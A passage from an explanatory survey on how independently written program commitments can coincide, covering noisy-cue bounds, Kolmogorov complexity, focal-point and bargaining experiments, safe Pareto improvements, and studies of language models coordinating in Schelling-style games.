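however many bits the players receive, as long as every possible answer is equally likely. With 10% noise, the exponent is −*k*/9. An answer of *k* bits is a choice among 2ᵏ options, which allows a comparison with players who have no cue at all:

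| Length of answer | Number of options | No cue | Copying, 10% noise | Upper limit, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 0.1% | 35% | 46% |
| 20 bits | About a million | 0.0001% | 12% | 21% |
| 100 bits | About 10³⁰ | About 1 in 10³⁰ | 0.003% | 0.05% |

A noisy cue is therefore far better than none, but the chance of a match still falls as the options multiply. Reducing the noise helps a great deal. With 1% noise, copying 100 bits succeeds 37% of the time, and the limit is just under 50%.

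The proof considers one possible answer at a time. Suppose both players use the same rule, and a fraction *q* of all strings leads to a given answer. The chance that both players' strings lead to that answer is at most *q* to the power 1/(1 − ε). This is smaller than *q*, the chance without noise, because flipping bits can turn player 2's string into one that leads to a different answer. When *q* is 2⁻ᵏ for each of the 2ᵏ answers, adding up these bounds gives the limit. A further step shows that using two different rules doesn't help.

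The players can sometimes do better than copying by agreeing in advance on 2ᵏ reference strings and each reporting the one closest to what they received. Bogdanov and Mossel prove that this method comes fairly close to the limit for long answers. With 10% noise, though, the success rate they guarantee exceeds that of copying only from around 260 bits, where copying succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. The method also requires an agreed list of reference strings, which parties who have never spoken don't have.

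Receiving more noisy bits doesn't make agreement certain either. According to *Deterministic Randomness Extraction from Generalized and Distributed Santha-Vazirani Sources* (2014), earlier work established that two parties who receive repeated pairs of related signals can produce a common random bit only if the signals have some data in common; similarity alone isn't enough. To agree on a single bit, two players can do no better than each report the first bit they received. With 10% noise, those bits match 90% of the time.

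### Why a fixed answer escapes the limit

Two players who always answer with 100 zeros match every time, whatever the noise. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the answers to be unpredictable. Its general form measures this by min-entropy. An answer has a min-entropy of *t* bits if no particular value has a probability above 2⁻ᵗ. The limit is then

2^(−*t*ε/(1 − ε)),

with *t* in place of *k*. A fixed answer has a min-entropy of zero, so the limit is 1 and rules nothing out.

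Bogdanov and Mossel had a practical reason to exclude fixed answers. Engineers want to derive identification numbers from tiny physical variations between chips, and a number that was the same for every chip couldn't tell the chips apart. But someone writing a copy-checker can use the most predictable text they can think of, because nobody can exploit a copy-checker by predicting its text.

This is why a focal point can work among a vast number of options. People who write 1 when asked for any positive number ignore nearly everything that differs between them and give an answer that hardly varies. An answer can also be long but mostly fixed. Suppose a commitment involves 100 two-way choices, of which a well-known template settles 95 and the authors' noisy cues settle the other five. With 10% noise, copying gives a match with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the limit is 68%. If the cues had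 to settle all 100, the authors would almost never match.

In the theorem, the players can choose their rules together beforehand, so it doesn't explain how they come to have the same fixed answer. Two strangers might have different fixed answers and never match. The theorem's model of noise is also only an analogy for shared culture, because people's differences aren't independent flips of unbiased bits, as the earlier example of a common style guide showed.

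### Choosing the simplest option

"Choose the simplest" looks like a promising rule for strangers, because it can pick out one item from an endless list and doesn't seem to depend on anyone's culture. Kolmogorov complexity makes it precise. The complexity K(*x*) of a text *x* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints *x*. This length depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proved the invariance theorem in the 1960s, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant *c* such that, for every text *x*,

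|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

This is because each language can run the other's programs through an interpreter, just as the universal machine in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) can simulate any other machine from its Gödel number. A short Python program for *x* becomes a Lisp program for *x* when you put a Python interpreter written in Lisp in front of it. The interpreter adds the same number of bits whatever *x* is.

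The theorem says less about rankings than it seems to. Suppose text *a* is simpler than text *b* in language U by a gap of *g* bits, so K_U(*b*) − K_U(*a*) = *g*. Moving to V can raise the complexity of *a* by up to *c* and lower that of *b* by up to *c*. Therefore

K_V(*b*) − K_V(*a*) ≥ *g* − 2*c*.

The languages are certain to agree that *a* is simpler only if *g* is greater than 2*c*. Suppose *c* is 300, and *a* takes 1,000 bits in U and *b* takes 1,500. In V, *a* could take 1,300 bits and *b* 1,200, which reverses the order. If *b* took 1,700 bits in U, it would take at least 1,400 in V, and *a* would still be simpler because it would take at most 1,300.

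How much this matters depends on *c*. Kolmogorov expected estimates from different reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) points out that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice. Even if *c* were only 300 bits, the gap would have to exceed 600 bits, or 75 eight-bit characters, and a whole copy-checker can be shorter than that. The theorem is most useful for long texts, where a few hundred bits hardly matter. *LT^2C^2* (2013) also notes the problem with short sequences and adds that, for any given sequence, some machine makes that sequence as simple as possible. An author could therefore design a language in which a particular contract counts as the simplest.

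So strangers who rank options by simplicity must first share a reference language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of reference machine one of the outstanding problems in the field and argues that it is equivalent to choosing an encoding scheme. It considers it easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. Strangers writing commitments therefore still have to choose a Gödel numbering.

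The invariance theorem holds for commitments because they are texts. It applies only by analogy to what people find simple, since people judge simplicity by what they are used to. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every text, so even two authors who use the same language can compare only the shortest descriptions they have found. They could instead look for the shortest copy-checker in an agreed language and take the first in alphabetical order if several have the same length. They can measure any text's length, but they still have to find the shortest one. If one author overlooks a way to save a character and the other finds it, they submit different texts and both programs defect.

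## Choosing which outcome to commit to

Parties who share a language, a code and a template still have to choose a target outcome, and they may want different ones. The choice is harder because matching commitments can sustain many outcomes, as the folk theorems show. Many of these are efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the sustainable efficient outcomes give player 1 anything from 1 to 3⅔, and player 2 gets less as player 1 gets more.

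### When both players insist

Take Oesterheld's lopsided arrangement, in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only 60% of the time, and suppose each player considers only its two versions:

| | Player 2 targets player 1's favourite | Player 2 targets player 2's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 targets player 1's favourite | 3.4, 1.8 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 targets player 2's favourite | 1, 1 | 1.8, 3.4 |

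Each player gets 1 if both insist on their favourite outcome or both give way. If only one gives way, they match, and the player who insisted gains 2.4 over that while the other gains 0.8. Insisting is therefore better whenever the other player gives way more than a quarter of the time. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each insists with probability 3/4. They match 37.5% of the time and expect 1.6 each, less than the 1.8 the disfavoured player gets from a match.

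In this game, mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to commit to, because it pays both players equally, at 3 each, and has the highest total. Other games have no such outcome, or have several that people could reasonably call fair.

### How a few cents can weaken a focal point

Schelling thought that focal points would still work when the players' interests conflict, because rational players would settle for less than their partners if that was what the clue suggested. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested this by asking pairs of people to choose X or Y. The instructions, which appear in Crawford and colleagues' web appendix, told both players that it was in their interest to match. If they chose differently, they got nothing. In the unequal games, one player got more if both chose X, and the other got more if both chose Y. Isoni,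 Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, report these results:

| Payoffs for matching | Chose X | Chance that a pair matched |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents was enough to bring the match rate below the 50% that people would get by tossing coins. In the $5.10 game, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than the others did, so selfishness doesn't explain the mismatches. In the $6 game, players leaned towards the outcome that favoured them, which also leads to mismatches.

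Crawford and colleagues suggest that people reason in levels. If a level-0 player looks at the payoffs first and uses the label only to break ties, any difference in payoffs makes the label irrelevant to that player's choice, and players at higher levels respond to that choice.

Higher stakes don't restore the label's power when players get unequal payoffs for matching. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, had 288 students choose between A and B once each. With equal payoffs of £0.50, £5 and £15, the chance that two players matched was 75%, 72% and 96%, respectively. When one player got 20% more than the other for matching, the chance was about 50% at all three stakes.

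### Claiming a share instead of choosing a label

People do better when the cue connects each player with a share. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, showed two players a grid with a base for each of them and some discs worth money. Each player separately claimed discs. If they both claimed the same disc, they got nothing, and otherwise each kept what they had claimed. In some games, one disc lay closer to each base. In the neutral games, the discs were equally far from both. The table shows how much of the available money the players could expect to earn in games with two discs:

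| Values of the discs | Each player has a closer disc | Neutral layout |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| £6 and £5 | 65% | 49% |
| £8 and £3 | 51% | 46% |
| £10 and £1 | 37% | 35% |

Closeness still helped when the values were £6 and £5, or £8 and £3, although much less than when the values were equal. With £10 and £1, it made no significant difference. These results count against the idea that any inequality makes a cue useless. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) suggests that being close to a disc may remind people of owning it, whereas an arbitrary X doesn't.

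The 2025 experiment used the same grids with 100 new participants, but settled each disc separately. Claiming every disc could therefore never reduce a player's own earnings, so a player who thought only about their own best reply would claim them all. Across 24 games, between 35% and 63% of players did so, and more than half did in only four games. Most of the others claimed one side of a split that divided all the money as equally as possible, as team reasoners would.

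Unequal payoffs and conflicting interests usually occur together. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The pizza night game*, separated them with a game in which one player gets more than the other wherever they meet, but neither cares where that is. Among the participants who claimed exactly one disc, these shares claimed the closer one:

| Game | Favoured player | Disfavoured player | Implied chance of agreement |
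|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | 94% | 94% | 88% |
| Unequal payoffs, no conflict | 93% | 88% | 83% |
| Unequal payoffs with conflict | 57% | 70% | 53% |

In the first game nobody was favoured, so the two figures are the same. In the last game, the players favoured by closeness were less likely than the others to follow it. Most people can therefore accept the smaller share when every solution gives it to them. Matching becomes difficult when a different solution would reverse the shares, as it would for two authors choosing a target.

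### Equal division and its rivals

Equal division is the most obvious candidate for a focal rule. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden that the review describes, two players could divide £10 if they pooled four aces. Of those who held two aces, 95% demanded £5. When the aces were split three to one, only about half of the players demanded £5. Some of the others demanded a share proportional to their aces, but only 12% of the players with three aces demanded £7.50, while 24% demanded £6, a compromise between equal and proportional division.

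Which outcome people choose also depends on their backgrounds. Jackson and Xing (2014) gave players from India and the United States two unequal options and one equal one. When no label drew attention to an option, people chose the equal one most often. When a label highlighted an unequal option, Indian participants were more likely to follow it, while Americans responded more to a label on the equal one.

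Equality is also ambiguous. Suppose two parties can divide their time between two projects. Project A gives party 1 a payoff of 4 and party 2 a payoff of 6, while project B gives party 1 a payoff of 12 and party 2 nothing. If their commitments don't match, both get nothing. They could split the time equally or equalize their payoffs, and those rules lead to different targets.

Bargaining theory offers other rules. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they get without agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. If the parties spend a fraction *t* of their time on project A, party 1 gains 12 − 8*t* and party 2 gains 6*t*. The Nash solution maximises (12 − 8*t*) × 6*t*, which gives *t* = 3/4. Party 1 could gain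 at most 12 and party 2 at most 6, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires (12 − 8*t*)/12 = 6*t*/6, which gives *t* = 3/5.

| Rule | Time on project A | Party 1 gets | Party 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0% | 12 | 0 |
| Equal time | 50% | 8 | 3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 60% | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Nash solution | 75% | 6 | 4.5 |
| Equal payoffs | 86% | 5.14 | 5.14 |

All five outcomes are efficient, and each rule has some merit. But if party 1 targets 60% and party 2 targets 75%, their copy-checkers don't match and the parties get nothing.

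The two bargaining solutions differ in whether ruling out an option that neither solution selects can change the result. Suppose an outside rule limits project B to 80% of the time. The Nash solution doesn't change. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from 60% to about 65% on project A, because the most party 1 could gain falls from 12 to 10.4. Both solutions have an advantage over equal payoffs, since they don't depend on the units in which each party measures its payoffs. If party 1 halved all its payoff numbers, equal payoffs would require 60% of the time on project A instead of 86%. Parties with no common unit, such as money, can't use equal payoffs.

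Experiments don't support a single rule either. Alvin Roth and colleagues had pairs bargain over 100 points, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize. The Nash solution is always 50 points each. But if the prizes are $20 and $5, the players have equal expected earnings, of $4 each, only when the player with the $20 prize gets 20 points and the other gets 80. When players knew only their own prizes, they often agreed on 50 points each. When both knew both prizes, they often moved towards equal earnings. An author who wants to predict the other side's rule may therefore need to know what information the other side has.

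In Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, players who could communicate and adjust their claims for 90 seconds mostly found an efficient and minimally unequal split. Closeness mattered mainly when there were several such splits, where it influenced who got the larger share. Authors who write separately can't adjust their claims this way.

### Racing to commit first

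A party might try to settle the outcome by committing first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other to choose between swerving and crashing. The same tactic works in the lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma. If player 2 learns that player 1 has committed to the version worth 3.4 to player 1, player 2 does best to accept 1.8.

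Each party therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, and perhaps before it has thought carefully. This situation is called a commitment race. If both commit to their favourites without knowing the other's commitment, both get 1. A party that predicts the other's commitment and treats it as fixed has in effect moved second, even if it wrote its own commitment first.

People take the order of moves as a cue even when it carries no information. In experiments by Russell Cooper and colleagues in 1993, pairs played a Battle of the Sexes. When both players chose at the same time, they reached one particular player's favourite outcome 19% of the time. When that player chose first but the other couldn't see the choice, they reached it 62% of the time.

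Racing to commit first helps only if the other side gives way, so one response is to make excessive demands unprofitable. Suppose two people are dividing $10 and one regards $5 each as fair. If the other demands $6, the first can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average. The first person then expects about $3.33 instead of the $4 they would get by accepting, but someone who foresees this response gains nothing by demanding more than $5.

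This still requires a view of what is fair. In the two-project example, suppose party 1 demands the 7.2 it gets under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, while party 2 thinks party 1's fair share is the 6 it gets under the Nash solution. Party 2 then accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the parties expect about 6 and 3. Party 1 gains nothing by its demand, and party 2 gets less than under either solution. The loss is much smaller than if neither got anything, but it can happen even when neither party is greedy.

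Another reply is that both programs could begin with a handshake, in which they try to agree on a policy that is good for both. Winning the race then gains a party nothing, because it does best by being easy to cooperate with. But the handshake works only if the parties have compatible ideas of what is good for both. If it fails, each program can hold the other party's payoff slightly below what that party would have received under the program's own idea of a good policy. Party 1 then gets at most slightly less than 6, and party 2 at most slightly less than 3.6, so each would have done better by adopting the other's rule. This gives both parties a reason to be accommodating when they write their programs, but it doesn't determine which should accommodate the other.

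These replies weaken the case for committing early, because a greedy commitment does badly if many others resist it. But a party that expects to meet someone who will give way still has a reason to commit first. It is also unclear how the response to a $6 demand would extend to situations with many parties who have different histories and ideas of fairness.

### Renegotiating after a clash

Players can also prepare for a failure to match. A safe Pareto improvement changes the players' programs so that, whatever the original programs would have done, no player ends up worse off and in some cases at least one ends up better off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise fight over territory but could tell their delegates to accept a lottery in which each side's chance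 of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea for players who can't assign probabilities to what their delegates will do. DiGiovanni and colleagues apply it to players who do assign these probabilities and submit the program that seems best given them.

Their main example is a game in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for the people they represent, and each assistant names one of three time slots:

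| What the assistants choose | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 may expect player 2's program to choose slot 1 if it reads the text "always slot 1", and slot 2 otherwise. Player 1's best reply is then to submit "always slot 1". If player 2 holds the same belief with the slots reversed and submits "always slot 2", the players never meet.

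A renegotiating program contains an ordinary program as its default. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It applies its own rule for replacing that outcome with one that is at least as good for both players, and works out what the other program's rule would give.
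4. If both rules give the same replacement, it plays its part in that. Otherwise, it does what its default would have done against the other default.

If both rules replace every clash with slot 3, the players get 1 each instead of nothing. Under an assumption about how others treat players who renegotiate, adding this renegotiation routine never lowers a player's expected payoff, because the players get the default outcome unless their rules agree, in which case the result is at least as good. Players who prefer to renegotiate when their expected payoff is the same either way will therefore always renegotiate.

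### A minimum without agreement on the improvement

The original problem can come back at step 3. If player 1's rule replaces the clash with slot 1 and player 2's replaces it with slot 2, they still don't meet. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list a set of acceptable improvements. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap.

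Suppose the players can also randomise jointly over the slots, so that the efficient outcomes run from (3, 1) to (1, 3). Each player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome is 1. After a clash that gives both players 0, player 1 can add every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 between 1 and 3. Player 2 adds every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 1 and player 2 between 1 and 3. The only outcome they both add is (1, 1). Each player is sure to get at least 1, without having to guess which improvement the other would propose.

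Player 1 can still hold out for a payoff of 3, because the outcomes player 1 adds give player 2 no reason to refuse player 1's favourite. If player 1 also accepted outcomes worth 2 to player 2, player 2 would have a reason to refuse it and wait for one of those.

The sets also have to depend on the other program. Suppose player 2's program would otherwise settle on an outcome worth 2 to player 1 and 0.8 to player 2. If player 1's program always accepted an outcome worth 1 to each player, the selection rule might choose it, and player 1 would get 1 instead of 2. A conditional set avoids this because, against that opponent, it adds only outcomes worth at least 2 to player 1.

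DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that every player weakly prefers to make such additions, and that when all players do, each gets at least their lowest efficient payoff. The proof requires two assumptions about beliefs:

- Each player is certain that a program which doesn't renegotiate will treat a renegotiating program exactly as it would treat that program's default.
- Each player is certain that if they extend their set in this way, the other program will at most add some of the same outcomes to its own.

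Copy-checkers violate the first assumption. Suppose player 1 uses a copy-checker as the default inside a renegotiating program, and player 2 submits the same copy-checker on its own. Player 2's program finds a different text and defects, although it would have cooperated if player 1 had submitted the default alone. The program that yields only to the text "always slot 1" causes the same problem. A player who expects to meet such programs may lose by renegotiating.

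The players must also recognise each other's renegotiating programs and use the same selection rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing this rule involves no conflict of interest, because players can get the same outcomes under any selection rule by changing their sets. But they acknowledge that the choice is still a pure coordination problem, like choosing a programming language.

The value of the guaranteed minimum depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome in which one player gets 4 and the other gets 0 is efficient, so each player's lowest efficient payoff is 0. Two players whose lopsided commitments clash already get 1 each from mutual defection, so a guarantee of 0 adds nothing.

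### Why the guarantee can't be higher

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in bargaining problems, further rounds of renegotiation need not take the players far above the minimum, even if both players gain in every round. Their proof constructs beliefs under which the players stop just above it.

In a simplified version using the meeting game, suppose player 1 is certain that player 2's program will eventually accept any improvement that gives player 1 up to 2.9. When player 1 gets 2.9 in an efficient outcome, player 2 gets 1.1. Player 1 can therefore expect 2.9 by accepting only outcomes that give player 2 at most 1.1. Accepting outcomes that give player 2 more could only lead the selection rule to pick something worse for player 1.

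Player 2 believes the same about Player 1 and also lets the other player have at most 1.1. Both beliefs are wrong, but each program is the best reply to what its author believes. The players end up with 1.1 each, although 2 each was possible. If each had expected 2.99 instead of 2.9, they would have got 1.01 each, so no guarantee above 1 can hold for all beliefs of this kind. Ten rounds don't help, since the players can raise their offers by 0.01 in each round and still finish at 1.1. The beliefs also satisfy both assumptions, because neither player expects the other's set to change in response to their own.

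## Tests with language models

Researchers were writing rules to help artificial agents find focal points well before language models existed. According to Aharon and colleagues, Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster described four features in 2000 that can make an option stand out:

- Uniqueness: it is the only option with some property.
- Uniqueness complement: it is the only option without some property. Ford, the one ordinary make in a list of expensive cars, is an example.
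- Centrality: it lies in the middle, like 50 among the numbers from 1 to 100.
- Extremeness: it has the most or the least of something, like 1 or 100.

Agents also need to rank these features in the same way, or one may choose 50 and the other 1.

Later work on zero-shot coordination studies agents that different developers train separately and that must cooperate when they first meet. An agent that practises only with its own copies can pick up arbitrary habits that strangers don't share. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, explain that developers in this setting may agree on a general training method, but not on what their agents will do in a particular game. One such method, other-play, introduced by Hu and colleagues in 2020, trains agents to treat interchangeable options alike, as the consultants in Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's example have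 to do. In their game with three indistinguishable $12 objects and one $5 object, agents that had practised with their own copies might choose different $12 objects, whereas other-play would lead both to choose the $5 one.

Language models can play a new game from a written description, without practising it first. They are also trained on a huge amount of human writing, so they may have learned many of the cues that people use to coordinate.

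### Copies of a model and different models

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared 16 language models with 301 people in the United States. They adapted the design of Mehta and colleagues, asking 12 open-ended questions such as "name any city" or "name any positive number". One group could give any valid answer, a second earned a reward for giving the same answer as a partner, and a third earned one for giving a different answer. Each model answered every question 50 times in each condition, with no memory of its other answers. These were the agreement rates:

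| Partners | Any answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Every model matched its own copies more often than people matched each other, with rates from 40% to 92%. The models did better mainly because their answers were already alike without any reward for matching. The reward raised agreement by 14 percentage points for copies, 16 for different models and 17 for people. These figures may understate the reward's effect on the models, because the prompts in the two rewarded conditions also told them to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the unrewarded condition for 14 of the models, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%.

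The models changed their usual answers when they had to match. The number 1 rose from 5.8% of their answers in the first condition to 78.8% when matching, much like the switch from 7 to 1 in the human experiment. The letter *e*, the most common in English, went from the fifth most frequent answer to about half of all answers. But trying to match could also draw models away from answers they already gave reliably. Copies of two Claude models and of Phi-4 agreed less often when rewarded for matching. For one of the Claude models, agreement fell from 89% to 79%.

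Language models normally generate text partly at random, and reducing this randomness made copies agree more often. If two authors gave the same model the same prompt and removed all the randomness, they would in principle always get the same copy-checker, however odd its wording. But strangers would first have to agree on the model, the prompt and the settings.

Models can also use a shared cue without being told to. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put the same long identifier into separate prompts that asked for a yes-or-no choice. GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models applied similar numerical rules to the identifier and agreed 91–95% of the time.

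### Where models fell behind people

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on the multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had used in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main analysis pools the answers of seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. These models agreed more than people did when they simply picked an answer. When they had to coordinate, they held their own against the people in Amsterdam but did clearly worse than those in Nottingham. Three of the Nottingham questions produced the largest gaps:

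| Options | Most people chose | Models chose |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Mostly one of two options |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Usually the first in the list |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing | Money | Most often chocolate |

"Choose the first" is a good rule for two parties who see the same list. It failed here because the researchers shuffled the options, so the first option differed between runs. Parties to a commitment would need to know that they had the same list in the same order before relying on this rule.

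Models from a single family agreed more than the mixed group did, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they did better than people in Nottingham. It reports a higher adjusted index on the coordinating task for the Llama models (2.50) than for people (2.18), but states in the text that people did better.

Models can agree closely with each other and still disagree with people. When Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the adjusted index for the coordinating task was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham than for people alone. To match a model's commitment, a person would therefore have to consider what the model is likely to write, and the model would have to do the same for the person.

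### When opposite conventions both seem natural

In the game Cat and Dog, which Hayler and colleagues took from earlier work on zero-shot coordination, the players need a convention that doesn't exist yet. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and has to guess which it is, after seeing only whether Alice has turned on a light. The players share these payoffs:

| Player | Action | Payoff to the pair |
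|---|---|---|
| Alice | Ends the game | 1 |
| Alice | Removes the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
| Alice | Turns the light on or leaves it off | 0 |
| Bob | Declines to guess | 0.5 |
| Bob | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Bob | Guesses wrongly | −10 |

If "on" means cat to both players, they get 10, and the same is true if it means dog to both. If they use opposite conventions, they get −10. Removing the wall costs 5 but guarantees a correct guess, so it gives them 5 in total. Suppose Alice signals and Bob guesses, and their conventions agree with probability *m*. They can then expect

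10*m* − 10(1 − *m*) = 20*m* − 10,

which is more than 5 only if *m* is above 3/4. Since nothing in the game favours either convention, two strangers should remove the wall.

Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason" to prefer either convention, but then chose "on" for cat because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention and guessed wrong. Gemini 3 Pro chose the same convention consistently, so it did well with its own copies. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the signal gave Bob no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall and declined to guess when they received only a signal.

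The wording of the game changed the models' choices even though the payoffs stayed the same. Replacing "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light made the GPT models remove the wall more often, and Qwen3-14B and OLMo less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end it for 1 point.

Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy didn't help either. It removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75% without that information, and turned the light on every time, whichever animal it saw. The same information slightly raised agreement on the familiar questions in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment. Knowing that the partner is a copy helps only if the model's copies share a convention.

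### Programs that assume an order

Hayler and colleagues also asked five models to write programs for both roles in advance, and then paired one model's Alice with another's Bob. This is closer to the position of authors who write commitments separately. In a second game, the first player sees a card numbered 1 or 2 and signals with A or C. Both possible conventions earn 10, and the action B safely earns 8. In a third game, the payoffs guarantee 10 only if the players use A for 2 and C for 1. The programs earned these average scores:

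| Game | Safe option | A program playing both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Cards, either convention works | 8 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Cards, only the reversed order always works | 8 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Almost every program worked well with a copy of itself, so an author who tested only their own program would have seen no problem. In Cat and Dog, GPT-5.2's programs averaged 9.5 with each other but −3.0 with other models' programs. Claude Opus 4.5's programs usually disagreed even with each other, averaging −7.5.

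Many of the programs relied on ordering the options. This worked well in the second game because nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. The Cat and Dog game has the same structure, but its options have no order that everyone shares. Some programs put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so they used "on" for cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which gave "off" for cat. Strict alphabetical order would also have put "off" first. An author working in German might reverse the animals, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

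In the third game, the familiar order and the payoffs favored different choices, and models differed in which they followed. Models also differed when the researchers offered a choice between a lever worth 1.01 and one with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro chose the more valuable lever, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

These results help explain why models do so well in one study and so poorly in another. "Any positive number" has a well-known answer that different models can reach independently, whereas the meaning of a light bulb is arbitrary. Using copies of the same model raises agreement in both cases, but only if the model makes the same arbitrary choice each time. The payoffs also matter, because a mismatch on one of Ballestero and colleagues' questions earned nothing, while in Cat and Dog it cost 10 and a safe alternative was available. A match rate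 of 52% is far better than people managed on the open-ended questions, but in Cat and Dog signalling at that rate would earn an average of only 0.4.

### More reasoning

More reasoning doesn't reliably help. Aharon and colleagues ran the two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning levels and found no clear improvement, and sometimes a decline. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in the shuffled list anyway.

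Some of the extra reasoning produced facts that a partner was unlikely to think of, and a reason for a choice helps only if the partner finds the same one. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People often chose 2000 when simply picking a year or guessing someone else's pick. Many models chose 1979, the only prime number in the list. GPT-oss-120B, when given a prompt about local culture and a high reasoning level, often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league.

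The results in Cat and Dog were mixed. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort, because longer reasoning made it more likely to assume a convention that didn't exist. More recent models removed the wall more often when they reasoned more, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
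| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Even at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2 did. So better models are not always better at recognising that they share no convention with a stranger.

### Instructions about how to choose

Giving every model the same meta-norm had little effect on coordination in the mixed group. Aharon and colleagues did this by listing the four features from 2000 in the prompt and ranking them, with uniqueness first, then extremeness, centrality and uniqueness complement. For the Llama models in Nottingham, the adjusted index for coordinating fell from 2.50 to 2.05. The ranking probably didn't help because the models still had to decide which properties counted. For example, Ontario is the only Canadian option in its list, but Florida also has properties that no other option shares.

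A prompt about culture worked much better. For the coordinating task in Nottingham, it told the model that it was from the city, that its partner was a person from there, and that it should consider what they would both like. With this prompt, the mixed group of models agreed at least as often as people in both cities. On the question about times of the week, nearly all their answers were Saturday night, giving an adjusted index of 4.74 out of 5. The prompt also changed the partner from a model to a person, but that change alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since telling models that they faced a person made little difference in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment.

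The cultural prompt helped models agree with each other more than it helped them agree with people. In Nottingham, mixing GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's lowered the adjusted index by 0.87 without the prompt and still lowered it by 0.49 with the prompt. In Amsterdam, the loss with the prompt was only 0.09.

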